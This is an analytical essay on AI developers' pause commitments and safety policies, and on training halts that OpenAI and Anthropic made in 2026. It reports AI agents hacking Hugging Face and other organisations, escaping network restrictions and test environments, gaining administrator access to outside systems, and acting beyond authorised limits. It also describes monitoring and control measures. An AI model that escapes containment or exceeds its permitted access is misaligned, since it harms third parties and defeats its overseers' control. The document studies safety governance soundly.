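Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the next level. "Scaling" included improving algorithms as well as adding computing power.

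Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government, calls this promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Some supporters saw it the same way, as in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong titled *RSPs are pauses done right*.

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation. This change made the pause conditional on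 what rivals did, but the condition appeared only in a footnote.

Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. The first version required a sixfold buffer between the models Anthropic tested and the point at which a model might be dangerous. The second replaced this with informal estimates, because Anthropic had concluded that nobody could yet calculate the buffer with confidence. Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having defined ASL-4 in the detail it first promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

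Eight days before that release, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that the threat came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to it. That may be right, but a developer that narrows a standard about a week before having to meet it will find it hard to persuade anyone that the deadline had no influence.

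Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) retained the central promise, describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, which includes keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is now among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

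A promise to delay remains in an appendix. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, it depends on the competition:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
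| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost or less | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A competitor is close and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promised delay |
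| Anthropic's model is dangerous but not "highly capable" | No promised delay |

The last two rows follow from what the appendix omits. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it revised the policy in April 2026 to clarify that it remained free to do so. It seems to have used that freedom when it postponed pretraining from November to January, since Mathur reports that Amodei described the step as proactive.

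The fourth row probably describes the usual state of the industry. Anthropic rarely knows how well its rivals protect their unreleased models, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies. Both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so neither normally applies when Anthropic is uncertain. Those who argue for stopping therefore bear the burden of proof, as in the Lisbon test for government contracts.

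The standard for "highly capable" is also demanding. Anthropic would have to determine either that its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or that AI progress had doubled in pace, automated research was plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seemed likely to bring still faster progress. The baseline for the doubling is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

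METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by autumn 2026, mostly because of AI. That comes close to meeting this second definition, but METR used a different baseline and was very unsure of the figure, so its estimate doesn't establish whether the definition has been met. The policy leaves that decision to Anthropic.

Williams and Freund also point out that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would pause if it failed to keep even its unconditional commitments, such as the ASL-3 protections.

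### The powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that might enforce a halt. The trust is a small group with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic set it up to elect a growing share of the board of directors, eventually a majority.

Its powers under the scaling policy are narrower. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve the report and decide what to train or release. They then send their decision to the board and the Trust.

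The Trust's approval is required only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway. In that case, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This gives the Trust something close to a veto when the temptation to continue is greatest. However, someone has to decide whether the argument about rivals plays "a major role", and an executive who expected a refusal could put more weight on other reasons.

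Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer. Anthropic consults the Trust on changes to the policy, but the board decides. The Trust cannot order a training run to stop under any of these rules. Its power to choose directors could matter more, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a run.

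### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 replaced the threat of a pause with public goals. Anthropic (2026) keeps them in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, with a log of every change. The goals closely resemble safety milestones, because most have a date and some have a test. This is how they stood on 19 October 2026:

| Goal | Date first set | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Logged as complete on 2 April, with two projects |
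| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Complete on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| First phase of a model research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly achieved |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Logged as complete on 8 July |
| Prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Complete |
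| Oversight of training data, and alignment assessments | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved; retired on 19 October |
| Internal red-teaming better than outside bug hunters | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central, AI-monitored records of all critical development work | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| A "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |
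| Policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Added in October |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Added in October |

The red-teaming goal had the clearest test. Anthropic had to show that its automated method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters was at least as good as the combined efforts of outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws. It compared the two on eight questions across three generations of filters, making 24 comparisons. The automated method did better in 23 and tied in one, and it took a day or two, while the bounty had taken weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had set the test in February and has published enough for others to question the result.

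Ten days before the deadline for its secure environment, Anthropic moved the date. Its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old versions, says the company wanted the same people to work on its broader security upgrade, which it thought would do more good. That is a respectable reason to reschedule. In October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the goal but had not focused on the physical security controls in the plan, so the milestone would have earned no credit under the 0/100 counting rule.

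The alignment goal is more troubling. It was due on 1 October, and Anthropic retired it 18 days later. The company had published alignment assessments and kept Claude's Constitution, its statement of how the model should behave, up to date. But it had not tested its alignment arguments as extensively as intended. It had also stopped routine checks of its training data because they found nothing that other reviews had missed, which can be a sensible reason to stop. Retiring the goal left the roadmap with no dated alignment goal, even though Anthropic thought AI systems might be able to fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

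Anthropic writes that security depends on the weakest link, but its largest security goal is to make a strong majority of the improvements on its list, not all of them.

Anthropic doesn't have to stop any training if it misses a date. It calls the goals public targets, not hard commitments. It must report failures and changes in its next Risk Report, and it says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet the original. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews to create enough pressure. That may be true for goals that employees consider achievable. Williams and Freund suggested a firmer commitment to a minimum level of staff or spending for each goal, which Anthropic did not make.

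### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In its first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to develop a model further only if its risk after safeguards was rated "high" or lower, which excluded models rated "critical". The April 2025 version sets a Critical level for each type of danger. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI still promised to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

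A company can meet a requirement to specify safeguards long before it has built them. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by separately requiring the company to minimise the risk sufficiently during development, though OpenAI's leaders judge what is sufficient.

OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer. This is stricter than Anthropic's arrangement because OpenAI must halt by default and justify any exception.

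Under Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, the company would pause further development or deployment, or take other measures such as more precise tests, if a model reached the warning level before its safeguards were ready. The option of other measures let the company keep training while it re-evaluated the model. In the February 2025 version, Google added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

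Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, had the shortest rule. Meta would stop development if a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes it listed and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" greatly narrows this rule, because a model that made an attack much easier, but not newly possible, would fall into a lower category, for which Meta would withhold release but not stop development. Meta would protect a halted model against theft as far as was "commercially practicable".

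xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 that applied to future models, and it missed its own date in May for a final version. The policy it issued that August relies heavily on test scores. One target was for a model to lie less than half the time on a benchmark that measures dishonesty under pressure. xAI mentioned temporarily shutting down a system as one possible response to an imminent catastrophe. That is a plan for emergencies, and says little about a safeguard that is three months late.

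### The Seoul commitments

Several of these policies appeared in early 2025 because companies had agreed to publish them before a summit in Paris that opened on 10 February. They made this agreement in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the previous summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The companies also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

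Some companies did not publish their halting rules by the date they had promised. When the summit opened, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI were among those without a published policy, and xAI had only a draft. The companies faced no penalty beyond a little bad publicity, and no work stopped because of the delay.

Companies have published safety policies without fully committing to halt development. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the twelve policies that existed against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. They gave each policy a percentage for how fully its text met each criterion, and overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. One criterion was whether the company had a clear policy of putting development on hold when it could not bring its safeguards up to the required level. The best score on this criterion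 was 50%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 25% or less.

The scores are judgements about wording, and other readers might have given higher ones. A company could also behave better or worse than its policy requires. But the study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the scores were low even while the best-known promise to pause was still in force.

### Superalignment, a safety goal with a date

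In July 2023, OpenAI set a four-year goal to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It formed a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a great deal of computing power.

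In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its planned four years, moving the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

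The promise was hard to enforce from the start. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew fivefold, the team's share would be only 4%. OpenAI also published no schedule for providing it. A team that had received almost nothing after ten months could not prove that the company was behind, because OpenAI could say that most of the computing power would come later.

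No other work depended on the goal, either. OpenAI had not agreed to hold back a model if the research was late, so it lost some researchers and goodwill when it disbanded the team, but nothing was delayed. Anthropic's roadmap is more detailed and has a public log, but it also doesn't make other work depend on meeting its goals.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise is a collective action problem, in which companies that each act sensibly on their own may together produce a result that none of them wants. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation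 had not yet arisen.

Whether the argument holds depends on how much a pause lowers the developer's chance of being first. Suppose a careful developer has a 60% chance of being the first to build a highly capable model, and its only rival has a 40% chance. The chance of a catastrophe is 4% if the careful developer gets there first with unfinished safeguards, 1% if it pauses to finish them and still gets there first, and 6% if the rival gets there first.

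Risk without a pause = 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 6% = 4.8%

If pausing reduces the developer's chance of being first to 40%, the risk falls to 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4.0%, so the developer should pause. If pausing reduces that chance to 10%, the risk rises to 5.5%, and the pause does harm. Pausing lowers the risk only if the developer's chance of being first stays above 24%.

In this example, the developer could lose more than half its chance of winning before pausing became a mistake. A six-week delay would be unlikely to reduce its chance that much, but a delay of several years probably would, and Karnofsky's case is strongest for delays that long. He doubts that any developer could soon protect its models against the best-resourced states without stopping or nearly stopping its other work. Anthropic's old policy seemed to require protection of that sort for the most capable models. That is a reason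 to drop promises of very long pauses, but Anthropic dropped its promises of short pauses as well.

Karnofsky also argues that rigid rules distort safety work. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous halt, so everyone had a reason to find that it hadn't. He says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led to unreasonable decisions. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) recorded on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety argument, not a pause, and the new policy abolished the threshold two weeks later.

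Distant requirements also gave engineers little to work towards. Karnofsky contrasts them with the effort to make Claude resist misuse for biological weapons. That goal was hard but achievable, and many departments cooperated to meet it. He thinks goals like this lead to more safety work than standards nobody knows how to meet.

He also doubts that one developer pausing alone would alert others to the danger. A developer may spend years unable to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous. He expects that if it paused during that time, policymakers would think it was exaggerating and rivals would recruit its staff and investors.

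### What the critics answer

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to act on the old rule. He nevertheless considers it a broken promise on which people had relied. In his view it makes future trust and coordination harder, both between AI companies and between companies and governments. If the company best known for caution won't keep a promise to pause, its competitors have less reason to make one.

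The formal exception is a partial defence, since Anthropic had never promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. But the company put the pause in its announcements and the exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct that impression.

They also think the old promise had some value even if Anthropic would never have kept it. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been a visible breach and might have prompted public scrutiny or regulatory action. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. On balance, they prefer the new policy because they would rather Anthropic state honestly what it will do than make a promise it would abandon under pressure. Their support depends on how Anthropic carries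 out the policy and on whether other developers copy the reports and roadmap or only the weaker commitment.

The distortion argument seems to me to prove less than Karnofsky wants.

The pressure he describes arises because the developer decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. Giving that decision to someone else would relieve the pressure, as removing the penalty does. Version 3.4 also leaves Anthropic to judge its own lead, its rivals' safeguards and its own progress on the roadmap, and it could still have to stop if it found that it was well ahead. Anthropic replies that few organisations are both qualified to do outside reviews and free of conflicts of interest. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

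They add that if the real obstacle is a collective action problem, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since taken steps in that direction. Amodei called for regulators who could block training, and in October the company added two policy goals to its roadmap.

### Pausing together

If the trouble with a pause is that rivals carry on, they could agree to pause at the same time. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out how this might work:

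1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses certain work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose the rival in the invented race also pauses and reduces its risk from 6% to 2%. If each developer's chance of winning stays the same, the total risk is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.4%, far lower than the careful developer could achieve alone.

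Alaga and Schuett consider organising the scheme through voluntary pauses under public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. The voluntary version is the easiest to start, but also to leave. A contract is firmer, but competition law may prevent it, because companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Every version needs tests that the developers trust and a way to check that a rival's computers have stopped.

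Karnofsky objects that some developers don't want a joint pause. He believes companies not far behind the leaders would treat any slowdown as a chance to catch up. An agreement can reassure a company that is willing to stop if the others do, but it wouldn't do much to restrain one that would rather win. Pachocki's proposal for common limits on capability has the same problem, and the legal requirement may be the only version that works for such a company.

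## What made AI developers stop in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted work several times in 2026 without a joint agreement or a law that required it. As far as their published accounts show, each company decided for itself every time and chose what to exempt. OpenAI's main announcement, on 18 August, does not name the person or committee that decided.

| Developer and date | What prompted the halt | What stopped | Length |
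|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by 20 July | New kinds of failure during internal use | Staff access to a long-running model | No dates given |
| OpenAI, July | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Use of frontier models with code or internet tools in research clusters | Some jobs resumed quickly, others were still waiting on 18 August |
| OpenAI, summer | The attack | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
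| OpenAI, 7 August | Evidence that Astra might be Critical in cyber capability | Astra jobs that fell short of new security controls | Until each job met the controls |
| OpenAI, August | The attack and the Astra finding | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins by its models during tests | Some cyber tests and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments |
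| OpenAI, 20 September | An agent got onto the internet during training | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date |
| Anthropic, November | A higher standard for security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Weak detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | No end date |

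### OpenAI's halts in July and August

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended staff access to a model trained to work for long periods on hard problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught. The company built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

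A day later, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They had also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before the announcement. OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened, so no halt could have limited the damage.

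OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters when they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code and reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The halt therefore ended on different days for different teams.

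The second alarm concerned Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability and began to require monitoring whenever the model used tools. Technical staff had told a security conference earlier that week that OpenAI was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused only the Astra jobs that fell short of its new controls and still planned to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

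On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in RL training and the hold on its largest planned run. It gave both the attack and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the two-week pause only to the attack, and adds that the company kept certain larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer. The attack alone might therefore have been enough to cause the pause.

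OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. According to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model* (2026), a spokesperson said that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause and partly because the company spent extra time on safety. Monitoring continues after the halts and uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, so a job that needs 10,000 chips to run the model would need about 2,000 more to monitor it.

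OpenAI also introduced a much smaller kind of halt. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detection, so a dangerous job should stop within about an hour. This is a good trigger because it depends on an observable event and a deadline, and the job stops if the teams are unsure. It reverses the burden of proof in the Lisbon test, though only for one job at a time. It also can't help if the monitors miss the activity.

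### Did OpenAI follow its own halting rule?

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. Whether it kept that promise for Astra depends on when the rule began to apply.

Read literally, the rule applied only once Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made that designation by 1 September, which was 25 days after the company first raised the possibility. By then OpenAI had defined stronger controls, so it could argue that it had met the condition for continuing before the rule applied.

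Under a more cautious reading, a model that may be Critical counts as Critical until tests rule it out. OpenAI should then have stopped developing Astra on 7 August unless it had already specified suitable safeguards. It stopped only part of the development. Eleven days later, it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, and that some Astra training and testing already met them.

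OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Its rule required it only to specify safeguards, but it made each Astra job wait until the job met the new controls. For the jobs it stopped, this was stricter than the rule required. OpenAI also accepted in *Path to Astra* that safeguards against the model acting on its own had to cover internal development as well as release.

OpenAI probably followed the wording of its rule, but the rule seems to have caused little of the stopping. The broadest halts came after the attack on Hugging Face, and the framework did not require a halt after such an attack.

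The company was also changing the framework at the time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted its rulebook was outdated and was rewriting all of it. OpenAI itself said, more mildly, that it needed a broader approach that would build on and go beyond the framework. The summer's events gave it good reasons to revise the framework, but outsiders can't easily judge whether a developer has followed a rule while the developer is rewriting it.

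### OpenAI's halts in September

On 20 September an agent in a training run got onto the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. In the incident report quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

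OpenAI had allowed the training based on a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. The argument relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient. Cooper calls this undiscovered rework in ordinary projects. OpenAI had treated the August controls as good enough to resume training, and under the 0/100 counting rule it would have had to subtract the points for them in September.

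Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, after more tests and repairs. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, counted from the day of the incident. The company stopped its other work only after stopping the affected run, so the other work may have lost less time.

OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though training had correctly penalised what the model did. This is the only outright termination among the halts in the table, and it applied to a single research model.

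The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra was different because the problem was the model's own behaviour. KTVU reported that OpenAI stopped the rollout after its researchers raised safety concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Closing a gap in the network would not fix this problem, since customers' computers are usually connected to the internet. OpenAI would have to change how the model behaves or restrict what customers can do with it.

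### Anthropic's halts

On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August, it claimed that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

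Anthropic gave more detail in its share-offering documents in October. Four models had escaped their test environments and reached outside computers, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error in tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. According to NDTV, Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or work together. The connection was a human mistake, which partly supports Anthropic's August claim. But one model used the connection to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, so the guardrails had not kept that model within its task.

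Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to Amodei's announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei added that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

It isn't clear when Anthropic made that decision. In share-offering documents filed on 26 October, it had already reported a delay of more than a month to the pretraining of a new frontier model, also to protect weights from theft. If this was the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, Anthropic had decided on it at least five weeks earlier, and investors could read about it before the company's shares began trading on 19 November. If it was a separate delay, pretraining had slipped twice, by more than ten weeks in total. An outsider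 would need the first planned date to know how late the project was, which is the same role the original baseline plays in the Nunn-McCurdy Act.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called the delays in launching models, internally and commercially, "costly". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that Anthropic had still released models in recent months, including updates to its top Mythos and Fable models. The pause therefore restricts the newest models while the existing business continues.

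Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams. Some of the pretraining engineers would have had less to do during the delay anyway, so moving them may have been a smaller sacrifice than it appears. Mathur reported that the group of more than 100 now moving includes senior technical leaders. Moving those leaders is probably a larger sacrifice, because Anthropic will want them back when pretraining starts.

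Anthropic found and fixed 18,000 security issues, a number Amodei said was representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If he is right, the number reflects better search tools more than unusually weak or careful security at Anthropic, and rivals should have a similar number of issues to fix. Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. This reduces its dependence on code it doesn't control, but the new code will need testing too.

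### Which halts were for late safety work?

Five of the ten halts in the table followed incidents. A capability finding led to the extra restrictions on Astra, while GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have failed alignment tests. The long-running model belongs in the same group, although its failures appeared during use rather than in testing. Anthropic delayed pretraining and held back new releases because its safeguards did not yet meet a standard.

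Strictly speaking, a halt is for late safety work only if the developer stops because it has not yet met a standard. The developer then knows before its next step that required work is unfinished, and it waits. An incident usually reveals that a safeguard the developer had counted as finished did not work. Nobody had reported that safeguard as late, and by then the model has already done something it shouldn't have.

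A safeguard can be on schedule and still be too late if developers find a capability that requires it sooner than planned. A failed alignment test shows a fault in the model, which can happen even when all the planned safety work is on time.

OpenAI's largest RL run is a mixed case. OpenAI put it on hold because of the attack and the Astra finding, but kept it on hold while gathering more evidence of alignment. The Astra jobs that needed better-protected environments were also held up by unfinished safety work. Anthropic's delay is a clearer case because, by Amodei's account, the unmet standard was the only reason for it.

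Nobody has shown that an Anthropic safety team missed a deadline. The company raised its standard, and its existing safeguards no longer met it. That is a good reason to wait, but a company that sets its own standard could also lower it to declare the work ready, though a published test would make that harder.

In his paragraph on the delay, Amodei names two things to improve, the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment, but gives no test for either. Mathur's account and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* describe the steps the company is taking, but they give no test either. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap had two security goals due on 1 January 2027: automated investigation of attacks and AI-monitored records of all critical development work. The company could have made either one a condition for starting pretraining, but Amodei's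 paragraph mentions neither.

### Were the halts too short?

Axios wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but that "neither is stopping". In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he postponed only one stage of one model.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, objects to the strategy behind the delay. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the industry so that other companies adopt its safety practices. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in a race that spreads them while bringing superintelligence closer. If he is right, six more weeks spent on the same practices will not help much.

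A rough calculation supports the view that the delay is short. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. If the doubled pace lasted a year and the six-week delay stopped all progress, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times (2 × 46 ÷ 52) as much progress as in a year at the old pace. The delay would cancel less than a quarter of the extra progress, and in practice it stops only pretraining.

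That calculation compares the delay with the speed of AI, but the delay was meant for finishing particular safety work. Six weeks could be plenty of time to tighten access to the weights but far too little to find out whether a model hides its intentions. Without a test for January, nobody outside Anthropic can say which kind of work the delay had to cover.

Some also doubted that voluntary halts would last. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* warned that commercial pressure might undo the August slowdown, since no outside body was enforcing it. OpenAI did halt again in September, soon after it began releasing Astra, which is some evidence against that prediction. But both times it stopped after one of its models had got past its controls. It has not yet shown that it would hold back an important training run for months when nothing had gone wrong.

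### Were they needless, or for show?

A developer that can see its security is too weak for the next model has little to gain by waiting for an incident to prove it. Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, and this is the simplest argument that the delay was needless. OpenAI's experience in July is a strong argument against that view. OpenAI waited until its models had attacked another company, and it learned of the attack a week late.

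A better argument is that a developer that stops falls behind companies that don't. Freedom Bunker pointed out that Google had released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also said sarcastically that China would surely adopt the limits Amodei wants. Google had disclosed in September that its own AI had hacked three companies during a test in May, so an incident doesn't always stop a developer from releasing new models.

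Pausing may, however, hurt a company's competitiveness less than it appears to. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley estimated that OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic because of safety problems in the autumn. OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, compared with at least 42 for Anthropic, though OpenAI's hold on its largest run lasted longer than its first pause. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively, though neither has quantified the effect.

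Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. METR's review gives this some support. It covered three models whose training had finished between July and October, so Anthropic had recent models to work on, and a gap before the next pretraining run could have been convenient.

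Other commenters thought a fake delay was unlikely. Jacob Young expected an employee to expose it, and a user called Afterimage argued that Anthropic would lose trust and gain very little. These arguments are reasonable, but they only concern incentives. It would be better to check whether the computers reserved for pretraining stood idle, ran safety work or trained other models. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, who may be able to find out.

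The charge that Anthropic is serving its own interests has more to do with the laws Amodei proposed in the same essay than with the delay. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules aimed at developers who can afford large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He could be right about the laws even if the delay is genuine. A six-week delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself doesn't shut anyone out, and it gives smaller rivals time to catch up.

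## What evidence is enough to restart?

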